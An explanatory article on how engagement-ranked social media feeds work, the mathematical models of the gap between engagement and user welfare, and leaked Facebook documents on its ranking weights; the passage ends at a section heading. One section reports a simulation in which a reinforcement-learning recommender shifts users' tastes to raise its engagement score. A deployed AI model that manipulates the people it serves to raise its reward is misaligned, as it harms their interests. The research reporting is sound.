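# How the harms of engagement-optimizing recommender systems were exposed

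## How an engagement-ranked feed works and why its measure can mislead

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how that user will respond. Recommender systems build the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X, and shopping sites, film services and news apps use them too. On social media, most of them rely mainly on engagement, meaning users' recorded clicks, likes, comments, shares, watch time and return visits. Companies can count these continuously for every user, but they have no similar count of how many people were glad of the time they spent or slept badly afterward.

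People outside the companies learned about that gap piecemeal. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager turned whistleblower, gave Congress a large set of the company's internal documents. Lawsuits forced the release of more documents, and researchers ran their own test accounts and experiments. This evidence is hard to judge without knowing what the software computes.

### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

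When someone opens an app, the software doesn't have time to evaluate every post on the platform. It first uses a fast, rough step to narrow the pool to a few hundred candidate posts, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Some candidates come from accounts the user follows and others from accounts the user doesn't follow. The notes to X's public code list one source for each kind.

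A model then estimates how likely the user is to like, comment on or share each candidate, and how many seconds the user will spend on it. The model uses records of past behavior, and Narayanan summarizes the method as looking at how similar users engaged with similar posts. Individual predictions are poor. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok, an outlier, the figure was a little over 5%. The predictions are much more accurate in aggregate, though.

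Next the predictions become a single number, the ranking score. Engineers at Meta have described the version behind Instagram's main feed in some detail. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, write the score of a candidate *c* as a weighted sum:

$$s(c) = \sum_j w_j \, p_j(c)$$

Each *p* is a prediction, such as the probability of a like, and each *w* is a weight that fixes how much that response counts. The live formula is messier. Instagram's also multiplies some groups of terms, and full ranking functions often hold hundreds of extra ones, according to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, who wrote up a workshop of platform staff and academics. Responses can also count against a post. In the code that Twitter released in 2023, the predicted chance of negative feedback such as "not interested"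 carried a high weight, as Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

The software sorts posts by score, then spreads out posts by the same author, which would otherwise crowd the top. Engineers train the next version of the model on records of what users do as they scroll. People pay more attention to posts near the top, so a click partly reflects a post's position. Habit also affects the records. Chen and colleagues found that on Instagram, the like prediction has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's own past rate of liking, so much of the prediction reflects the viewer rather than the post.

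The following example shows where this can go wrong, using invented numbers and probabilities far higher than real ones to keep the sums easy. Ana has two posts waiting. One is a friend's holiday photographs, which she would like and scroll past. The other is a stranger's post sneering at her town, which she would read twice, perhaps answer angrily, and later wish she had never seen.

| Response | Weight | Photographs: prediction | Photographs: points | Sneer: prediction | Sneer: points |
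|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Share | 10 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Seconds of viewing | 0.01 | 8 | 0.08 | 20 | 0.20 |
| **Ranking score** | | | **0.63** | | **1.35** |

The sneer ranks first, with more than twice the next-highest score, even if every prediction in the table is accurate. Ana really is four times as likely to comment on it. The score is misleading because it gives a furious comment the same weight as a friendly one. When Ana replies, the system adds her reply to its training data as another sign that posts like this hold her attention.

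Suppose the company also asks a sample of users whether they would rather not have seen a post, and trains a model to predict the chance that a user will say yes. The model predicts 2% for the photographs and 20% for the sneer. If that prediction has a weight of −5, the photographs score 0.53 and the sneer 0.35, so the photographs rank higher. With a weight of −2, the sneer still ranks higher, 0.95 to 0.59. The order flips at −4. The formula doesn't determine which weight is right, so the company has to use some other measurement to decide.

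### Predictions, test metrics and revenue

That other measurement is usually an A/B test. The company randomly assigns some users to a changed version of the product, leaves others on the current one, and compares the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be noise must come from the change. Chen and colleagues report that Instagram tests every new term in its score this way, and that the core measures in these tests are sessions (separate visits to the app) and daily active users.

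A change can count as a success even when its effect looks tiny. *SWIM* (2026) describes a seven-day test on 5% of the traffic of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users. Engineers changed how the system picks among candidate lists of videos. Time in the app rose by 0.351% and a seven-day retention measure by 0.048%. Users already averaged over two hours a day, so the gain in time is about 25 seconds each per day, or nearly three million hours a day in total if everyone got the change. Neither measure shows whether users benefited from the extra time.

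A claim that a company "maximizes" something could refer to the model's training target, which is a single response such as a like or the seconds spent on a post; the product team's test metric, such as sessions; or the commercial goal, which is revenue. Meta has warned investors for years that its revenue may suffer if users "decrease their level of engagement with our products". *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) cites this warning alongside Mark Zuckerberg's denial to Congress that more time on the feed had ever been Facebook's goal.

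Executives can be talking about the test metric while their critics are talking about the ranking score. In 2026 Instagram's top data scientist told a Tennessee jury that the company wants more sessions from teenagers, not more raw time, but admitted that time had been rising, according to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*. That statement is about the test metric. It is compatible with the engineers' own account, in which predicted time spent is one of the signals in the score. A post can rank higher because users are expected to spend longer on it, even if the company judges its teams on something else.

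A/B tests also miss some effects, including some that matter to the company itself. Launch tests typically run for a week or two. Narayanan notes that Facebook found that more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year. When YouTube pushed down videos it had classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and exceeded the comparison group's. A team that stopped at three weeks might well have dropped the change. Companies therefore keep some "holdback" groups without new features for six to twelve months, though only for a small share of their changes.

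However long a test runs, it will miss other harms. If a feed spreads election misinformation, the consequences fall on both groups of users and on people who have never opened the app, so comparing the groups will not reveal them. Ordinary tests can also miss effects on individuals. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes can alter how often users report experiences such as harassment, but seldom move well-being or satisfaction enough for a typical experiment to detect. The effect may be absent or merely small, and even a small effect is important when it reaches a billion people.

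### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of the thing they want. Engagement became the proxy for feeds because it can be measured quickly. The software must choose a post immediately, and nobody has a good way to measure how a single choice affects a user's contentment or the company's revenue a year later, whereas a click registers within seconds. Engagement is also a reasonable proxy, because people do often click on what interests them and nobody uses a feed that produces no engagement.

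Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Clickbait is the standard example. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, which grew out of a 2020 workshop on recommender systems, says it "lives entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks". The problem arises partly because sorting by an imperfect measure tends to bring to the top the items whose value it overstates, an effect that researchers have also modeled formally. The people who make the posts then adapt to the measure. Clickbait thumbnails became ubiquitous on YouTube while it ranked by click-through rate, before 2012. On TikTok, where watching a video to the end is a strong signal, videos under 15 seconds continued to dominate after the company lifted its length limit, and Narayanan suspects the ranking is why.

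Zuckerberg acknowledged in 2018 that as content nears the limit of what the rules allow, it tends to draw more engagement, including from people who later say they disliked it.

User welfare means how well users fare, by their own considered judgment or by measures such as mood and health. It is not simply what people say, as opposed to what they do, and every way of measuring it has critics. Some engineers would start from behavior, arguing that if people keep watching, a designer has no business deciding that they should be doing something else. Narayanan answers that feeds draw on quick, automatic reactions, so someone may dwell on an angry video and regret it later. The worry about paternalism remains, though, because people can also misjudge what they enjoy or claim more high-minded tastes than they have.

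Surveys measure stated preferences, which are what users say they want rather than what their behavior suggests. Few users answer surveys, and those who do differ from those who don't. Companies therefore train models to predict the missing answers, but one platform at the 2024 workshop reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between such predictions and real answers. Well-being scales come closer to measuring what most people mean by faring well. But many things besides a feed affect a person's mood or life satisfaction, so one change to the ranking will barely show in the scores. A person may also reasonably accept a worse mood in order to follow the news. A finding that a feed harms its users means little unless readers know which of these measures the researchers used.

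### A history of repairs

The earliest recommender systems asked people what they thought. GroupLens, built in the mid-1990s for the discussion forum Usenet, collected single-keystroke ratings, and Netflix later used star ratings. Most people would not rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to clicks, and by the mid-2000s Google News was choosing stories based on users' click histories, as Partnership on AI recounts.

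Ranking by clicks encouraged clickbait, so in 2012 YouTube switched to a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks dropped at first but retention rose in the long run, so the change worked by the company's own standards. In 2018 Facebook adopted meaningful social interactions (MSI), a metric weighted towards comments and shares that was supposed to favor friends and family over publishers and brands. Leaked documents later revealed the actual weights, which are a likely reason divisive posts did so well.

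A more recent measure is the number of sessions, or how often people open the app. Opening an app is more of a choice than watching one more video in an endless scroll, so Cunningham and colleagues class return visits as retention, separately from what people do with individual posts. But people may also return out of habit or because of a notification. Sessions have not replaced the older measures in the ranking score. Instagram's engineers judge the feed by sessions but still rank posts by predicted likes, comments and time spent.

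In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, announced new models that would better predict viewing time and whether people read a post to the end, but X had not explained when they would take effect or how much they would count, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Mick, who read the public code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X is also preparing to stop counting predicted replies for posts that fish for replies. Each change responds to abuse of an earlier measure by using another record of what people do in the app.

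Platforms don't rank feeds purely by engagement. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop said they already used surveys about individual items. YouTube predicts users' satisfaction and uses the prediction in its ranking, and LinkedIn favors posts that its models class as sharing knowledge and advice. The mix differs between companies. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) notes that modern feeds generally optimize for more than engagement but that Twitter's relies predominantly on it. Companies add these other signals for various reasons, including advertisers, regulators and conscience. Still, much of Cunningham and colleagues' argument for such signals is that they raise long-term retention, and a survey term that reduced sessions would be hard to justify in a launch test that counts sessions.

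### Promotion is not yet harm

Showing that a feed harms its users requires evidence that it promotes certain content more than another way of choosing posts would, and that users are worse off as a result. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for both.

In a study of X published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and their colleagues surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and compared each person's feed of followed accounts with the algorithmic "For You" feed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's stated values than posts that matched them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). This does not show that users were worse off, since people may benefit from seeing views they reject. Epstein grants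 that a feed re-ranked by stated values could end up only echoing the user's tastes.

People who quit an app for a month and report better moods may well be better off without it, but the cause could be fewer notifications or the hours regained rather than the ranking. Published code does not show whether ranking causes harm either. Researchers told Engadget that X's release lacks the kind of transparency that would help anyone understand how the platform works (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). The most direct way to connect promotion with harm is to change only the ranking for randomly chosen people and then measure how they fare. Companies can run that experiment on their own servers, but outsiders have had to improvise, for instance with browser extensions that re-order a feed after it arrives, like the one the Stanford team built to sort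 posts by a user's stated values.

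## Mathematical models of the gap between engagement and welfare

Companies log nearly everything users do in their apps. Several groups of theorists have used mathematical models to examine whether those logs are enough to tell if a feed leaves people worse off. They describe a simplified user, give the platform only behavioral data, and work out what happens when the platform optimizes engagement. This work can establish that a gap between engagement and welfare is possible and what would cause one, but not how large the gap is on Instagram or TikTok.

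### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may want more, or may hope the host will put it somewhere else. A host who goes only by how much the guest ate will refill it. In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform, like a well-meaning host, wants only to make its users happy, so any harm they find cannot come from the profit motive.

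Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who has an impulsive side and a deliberate side and sees items one at a time. After each item, the impulsive side wants another with probability *p*, which they call the "moreishness" of the content. If it does, the user continues without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the deliberate side decides. The deliberate side gets an average value *v* from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability *q*. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. With every item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

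A session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The deliberate side stays interested for 1/(1−*q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. The user then continues until the impulsive side lets go, which takes another *p*/(1−*p*) items on average and loses *W* on each. The expected session length *T* and the expected utility *S* (the value of the visit as the deliberate side judges it) are:

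$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The user's deliberate side also decides whether to open the app. If a visit would have negative value on average, the user stays away, and engagement and welfare are both zero.

If *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, the user wants ten items and gains 20 from them. The table shows what happens as the platform increases only the moreishness of its content.

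| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per session | Unwanted items | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 1 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0 (user stays away) | – | 0 |

A product team testing these changes one by one would see sessions almost triple in length and would approve every step up to 0.95. At 0.96 a visit would be worth −4, so the user would quit. Engagement peaks just before that, at 30 items, where a visit is worth exactly zero. Kleinberg and colleagues, who compare quitting to going "cold turkey", prove that this always happens when only moreishness changes.

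The sudden collapse depends on strong assumptions. Users have to judge correctly what an average visit is worth to them, and someone who underestimates the unwanted part would keep returning even when visits leave them worse off. All users also need equally good alternatives. If their alternatives differ, they will leave at different points and total engagement will fall gradually. The paper has no platform data showing such a collapse.

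More engagement can also be good for the user. Moreish content is often more enjoyable, so suppose that *v* rises from 3 to 4 as *p* goes from 0 to 1. Utility then rises from 20 to about 25 as sessions lengthen from 10 items to 12. Beyond that point utility falls, but sessions keep growing to nearly 40 items, where a visit is again worth nothing. Longer sessions therefore indicate higher utility only up to 12 items, and a platform can't tell from session lengths alone when it has passed that point.

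Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content differs from the content that serves users best, it must either be more moreish (harder to stop consuming) or hold their interest for longer while giving them less per item. The second can happen even to someone with perfect self-control. For example, a person who wants to pair headphones with a phone spends more time on the platform but is worse off if they have to watch four poor tutorials instead of one good one.

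They also prove that engagement can be trusted when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. If *p* never exceeds 0.1 and average values stay within 0.1 of 3, the user in the ten-item example loses at most about 2.3 out of roughly 20 when the platform maximizes engagement. If *p* can reach 0.9, the proven limit on the loss is more than the whole 20, so the guarantee is worthless.

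### Two feeds with the same session data

A platform can't estimate moreishness from its logs of activity within sessions. For example, suppose *v* is still 3 and *W* is still 1. On feed A, users want 8 items on average and impulse adds 3 more (*q* = 7/8, *p* = 3/4). On feed B, they want 4 and impulse adds 7 (*q* = 3/4, *p* = 7/8). Sessions average 11 items on both feeds, and the whole distribution of session lengths is identical because swapping *p* and *q* doesn't alter it. More sessions therefore wouldn't help the platform tell the feeds apart, even though a visit to feed A is worth 13 and a visit to feed B is worth 1.

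Neither good intentions nor independence from the company solves this problem. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in re-ranking a feed using only the user's activity would also have to favor engaging content.

### Sensible choices and unmeasured enjoyment

One objection to the two-selves model is that adults know what they want. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) finds a gap between engagement and welfare without assuming any weakness of will. In its model, users choose rationally between the recommended items and doing something else. Most users prefer popular items, and a minority prefers niche ones. The platform doesn't know at first which type each user is. It can see whether a user picks an item, but not how much the user enjoys it.

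Ben, a hypothetical viewer, loves silent films. If the service offers him only current hits, he watches one on eight evenings out of ten, because it is slightly better than nothing, and gets 2 units of enjoyment each time, for a total of 16. If it also offers silent films, he watches one on nine evenings and gets 10 units each time, for a total of 90. Adding silent films raises his viewing by an eighth and his enjoyment more than fivefold. In an audience with few people like Ben, total viewing would hardly change. Ranking by predicted engagement tends to show mostly hits, because a viewer whose tastes are unknown is most likely to watch those, and Ben then never gets the chance to reveal his taste for silent films.

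The proposed remedy is a policy called PEAR, which shows new users a mix of popular and niche items and learns from what they pick. Besbes and colleagues show that the policy raises utility substantially with little loss of short-term engagement, because users can still choose popular items while it learns. For a platform that gives enough weight to the future, PEAR comes close to the best possible result on both utility and engagement.

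PEAR can raise utility without measuring it because Besbes and colleagues assume that niche items are worth a great deal to the people who like them, and that people pick what is good for them. These assumptions supply the information that PEAR does not measure, so its result does not contradict the lesson of feeds A and B. If some content were moreish instead, the same exploration could just as efficiently identify what each user finds hardest to resist.

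### The cost of correcting the system

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how much users would have to do to fix the problem themselves by ignoring what they don't want. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Her deliberate side chooses whether to start listening, and her impulsive side determines how long she continues. The system infers what sort of listener she is from what she starts, and recommends whatever should keep her listening longest.

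To get calm music she must turn the singer down, which means giving up some pleasure now for better recommendations later. When the system's other users pull it towards the singer, Shirali finds that refusing is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead:

$$\text{planning horizon} > \frac{r_{\text{calm}}}{r_{\text{calm}} - r_{\text{singer}}}$$

Here *r* is the reward she gets from each kind of music, and the horizon is roughly how many recommendations she takes into account. If the reward is 5 for calm music and 4 for the singer, she has to think five recommendations ahead. If the reward for the singer is 4.5, she has to think ten ahead, because each improvement is smaller and it takes more of them to make up for what she gave up. A listener with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time. Her choices then match those of someone who actually prefers the singer, so nothing in her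 behavior leads the system to change its recommendations.

A small signal designed to take effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, helps. Suppose the singer holds the user's attention twice as long as calm music, and the effort of clicking reduces the user's reward by 0.5. In the version where calm music is worth 5 and the singer 4, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. These conditions favor the user, because Shirali assumes that people know their own rewards and that the system models their strategies correctly, and leaves out creators who adapt to both people and the system.

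### Feedback loops and crowds

Each model so far follows a single user, or several users who affect each other only through what the system has learned. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, examines what happens when millions of people supply the training data for one another's feeds. Because a feed shapes the behavior it is later trained on, small early differences can grow each time the cycle repeats.

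Lerman's clearest evidence is MusicLab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs came to dominate, but the winners varied widely between identical copies of the market. The researchers measured each song's quality in a separate group and found that it predicted success poorly. MusicLab had real participants but no personalization, so it shows that ranking by past behavior can mislead a crowd but doesn't establish that any particular feed does.

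*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) simulates personalized recommendations for users who have fixed tastes but only partly know what they will like, so they rely on the ranking as well as their own judgment. Feeding their choices back into the recommender made their consumption more similar and lowered their utility, even though their tastes did not change.

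Lerman argues that quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgments, so a system trained on behavior mostly learns the reactions. If so, more data of the same kind will not help, and neither will better models, because "functional misalignment is not a prediction error". Publishing the ranking rules would not protect users either, although Lerman supports doing so. The argument fits feeds A and B well. It is much weaker when Lerman traces polarization and eating disorders to the same mechanism. The paper is conceptual, with no formal model or new data, and Lerman concedes that researchers still dispute the causal effect of social media on mental health. If Kleinberg and colleagues are right that engagement serves users well when little of the content is moreish, Lerman's account also does not apply to all content.

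### Changing what users want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has claimed that a recommender system may raise its score by changing users' preferences instead of satisfying the ones they have. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, perhaps because more content exists for them or because people who hold them respond more predictably. A system optimized for engagement would then score higher by moving people towards those tastes. It could do this without intending anything or representing what a preference is.

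Whether a system has this incentive depends on the period over which it is trained to maximize reward. A system trained to pick each item for the immediate response gets no extra reward for influencing how the user responds later. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect the most reward over many steps, so the system can favor a recommendation that does poorly now if it changes the user in a way that increases later reward.

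In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues demonstrated the effect on simulated users. They represented tastes as directions on a circle and started all users near 130 degrees. They made users' choices less random around two other directions, so a recommender could get more engagement there. A recommender trained with reinforcement learning moved users' tastes away from their starting point and gathered them in one region. It scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for a recommender that looked only one step ahead. But judged by users' initial tastes, what they consumed was worth −0.08 under the reinforcement learner and 1.99 under the short-sighted recommender, which also shifted tastes, though less.

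Carroll and colleagues then penalized the reinforcement learner for moving users away from their original tastes, and from the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. Engagement fell to 5.28, while the value measured by users' original tastes rose to 6.21. However, such a penalty can also discourage changes that people welcome.

These results come from a simulation designed to reward manipulation, in which users' tastes drift towards whatever they expect to be shown. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this, and wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice had "yet to be measured". From outside the simulation, they cite experiments that found that changing what people see can affect their moods and preferences, and work by YouTube and Meta on reinforcement learning for recommendations. So the ingredients for manipulation exist in deployed systems,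 but this evidence doesn't establish that any of those systems has learned to shift tastes for gain.

### Why a second measure is needed

Some behavioral data might reveal the gap. Session lengths cannot distinguish feed A from feed B, but the number of visitors might, because someone whose alternatives are worth 1.2 per item instead of 1 would still use feed A but avoid feed B. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest watching for long sessions combined with a shrinking number of users. They also suggest inserting breaks, because people who are still interested will carry on, while people held only by impulse will tend to leave.

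Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to infer utility from when people return to a platform. The approach, from researchers at Meta, is the most direct challenge to the pessimistic view, because return times are behavioral data too. It works only if visits that people value can be told apart from impulsive ones, and the researchers rely on their model of the user to do this. The break test has the same weakness, because it relies on an assumption about how breaks affect people. Kleinberg and colleagues say that such conclusions "cannot be inferred from data alone".

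Asking users after each session what it was worth to them provides a different kind of information. Honest answers would quickly distinguish feed A from feed B. On feed A, average value keeps rising with session length. On feed B, it peaks at about 7 items and then declines. By the formulas, a 20-item session is worth about 25 on feed A and about −2 on feed B. A small sample could be enough, because the company would only need to learn which kind of feed it has, not rank every post.

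*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) treats both choices and ratings as mixtures of an item's lasting value, called enrichment, and its temptation, so ratings are also an imperfect measure of welfare. Say a documentary scores 8 for enrichment and 2 for temptation, and a reality show scores 3 and 9. A viewer who gives enrichment 30% of the weight when choosing will pick the reality show, by 7.2 to 3.8. If she gives it 80% when rating, she will rate the documentary higher, by 6.8 to 4.2. The disagreement between her choice and her ratings reveals the temptation. The method depends on people being more reflective when they rate than when they choose, because if the weights were equal, ratings would repeat the choices. It beat rival methods in simulations and on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, but neither was a test on a live feed.

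A platform also cannot simply recommend what people say they value, because they may not watch it. One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix when it rented DVDs by mail and returned it unwatched four months later.

The timing of survey questions also matters because a feed can shift its users' preferences. Someone whose tastes have adapted to the feed may report being satisfied with it, so a survey taken only afterward would miss the change. Detecting the change requires answers from before the exposure or a comparison group that used a different feed. Companies can collect both and link them to their own logs, but an outsider who obtains only the logs, even complete ones, still has no measure of welfare to compare them with.

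## Leaked documents on how Facebook ranked its feed

Facebook's researchers had logs of users' activity, surveyed people about their feeds, and changed the ranking for randomly chosen groups. They posted the results on Workplace, the company's internal discussion board. Outsiders saw very little of this until 2021, when Frances Haugen, who had worked on the company's Civic Integrity team, leaked more than 1,300 internal documents. They include research reports, proposals and presentations, often with colleagues' comments.

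### How the documents became public

The Wall Street Journal got the documents first and in September 2021 published a series on subjects that included vaccine misinformation, teenagers' well-being and the ranking of the feed. Haugen, until then anonymous, identified herself on the television program *60 Minutes*. She also filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what US companies tell investors, and testified before a Senate subcommittee. Her lawyers gave Congress the documents, and a group of 17 US news organizations obtained redacted copies, according to CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation*. A group of European outlets had the same set, and according to NBC San Diego, both groups waited until 7 a.m. Eastern time on October 25 to publish so that every newsroom had time to read the material.

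Anyone can read part of the collection. The technology site Gizmodo published documents in batches from April 2022 to June 2023, after academics and a technologist from the American Civil Liberties Union helped review and redact them. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues list them by topic in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, and their release log adds up to fewer than 200 documents. Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab also set out to put an anonymized collection online as FBarchive, which New America's *Meta's Missteps* described before its launch.

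### What counted as meaningful

In January 2018 the head of News Feed, Adam Mosseri, announced that Facebook would favor posts from friends and family, and posts that "inspire back-and-forth discussion in the comments". Mosseri (2018) warned publishers in *Bringing People Closer Together* that they might lose reach. Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice, expecting people to spend less time on Facebook but get more from it, because research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with other people.

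The company had another, less publicized motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, the Journal's article on the change, Hagey and Horwitz reported that staff feared users might eventually leave. The two motives didn't necessarily conflict. In an internal training video, one employee reasoned that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

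Facebook then needed a number for each kind of interaction, and its staff produced the first set in little over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also looked at experiments that had given some posts a few extra likes or comments, and used them to predict how many more posts people would write in response. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN Business article, gives the resulting scale for the first half of 2018:

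| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least about five different words. Ordinary comments earned 15 points, according to CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*, and some RSVPs earned 30, according to Hagey and Horwitz. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A six-word insult from a stranger was therefore worth 9 points, nine times as much as an undiscounted like from a friend.

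The surveys and experiments behind these weights suggest which responses people like to get on their posts and which ones keep them posting. They don't show whether other users were glad to see those posts. Jenna Burrell of the nonprofit Data & Society pointed out to CNN that the document doesn't mention asking users about the content of posts.

Facebook used the points to rank posts, and it also used total MSI to judge whether a product change had worked. A change that reduced angry arguments could therefore look like a failure in testing, because the arguments earned points too.

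### How the formula favored angry posts

Facebook's staff knew about the problem with Ana's angry reply in the earlier example. In a December 2019 report titled "We are Responsible for Viral Content", a researcher noted that users who comment to complain don't know that commenting brings them similar posts. Zuckerberg once told a user in a public reply that the angry reaction could express dislike, but the formula counted it in the post's favor.

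A part of the formula that staff called "downstream MSI" added to the problem by promoting posts that were likely to be reshared. It raised a post in someone's feed if the system predicted that other people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A user might have no interest in a post and still see it near the top because friends of their friends were likely to argue about it. Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook's researchers found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

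Facebook had ways to push down posts it judged harmful, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. An average post scored in the hundreds, while a few scored as high as a billion. The usual penalty could cut a score in half, which made no practical difference to a post with a billion points. The Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) also reports that Facebook could give live video a multiplier of up to 600, because it wanted people to start using it. Facebook capped the multiplier at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

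The 2018 change worked by the company's main measures. In tests that August, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. According to one memo, users found posts from close connections more meaningful, and such posts were more trustworthy. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse. The published accounts don't include how many users said this, or whether people with the old ranking felt the same.

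### Publishers and parties adapt

In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were doing best. He cited a list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. At 15 points each, the comments alone would equal 240,000 likes, before any discount for arguments between strangers. Articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching readers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

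BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year, so Peretti had a reason to dislike the change. But Facebook's own analysis that November supported part of his complaint. Links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts had more negative comments, and the researcher found the same pattern across 13 other popular publishers and sites. This is only a correlation, and a controversial story can attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking, but it does show that a publisher could gain from provoking people.

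Political parties told Facebook much the same. In April 2019 two of its researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, which the team attributed to the new ranking. Parties in Spain said they were trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to suit the feed.

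These complaints all come from organizations that would rather blame Facebook than themselves for their attacks on opponents, and the Polish figure is the team's own estimate. In Spain, a security firm, Constella Intelligence, found 43% more insults and threats on public political pages over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence, which could also explain the increase. The best reason to take the complaints seriously is that a news company and parties in several countries, with little else in common, described the same incentive.

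### The angry reaction

When Facebook decided in 2017 to count each of its five new emoji reactions as five likes, one employee warned that favoring "controversial" posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. "Love" had the same weight as "angry", and Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticizes the Washington Post for focusing on anger in its headline and opening.

In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction to that of four likes. By 2019 its data scientists had found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation and on toxic political posts. Staff proposed lower weights for the reactions most common on such posts, but managers rejected the proposal. An employee later explained that "the voice of caution won out" because different weights would mean judging different emotions. This was a real concern because anger can matter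 a great deal to a protest movement against a corrupt government, as others in the debate had pointed out.

In 2020, Facebook reduced the weight of all the reactions to 1.5 likes, after research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. That September, after debating the change for more than a year, it set the weight of "angry" to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook didn't change, according to a document that Merrill and Oremus describe.

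Angry reactions were probably not the main problem, though. In 2020, users clicked "angry" 429 million times and "like" 63 billion times a week. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have earned posts only about 3% as many points as likes did. They could still matter for political posts, where they were concentrated, but a single comment was worth several angry reactions.

The company sometimes moved faster when MSI hurt usage. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing daily Android users in India, and by the end of September they had identified 11 countries where Facebook used a mixture of MSI and recommended video rather than MSI alone. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a drop in daily users shows up automatically in company data, whereas someone has to look for a link between emojis and misinformation.

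### Limits on reshares

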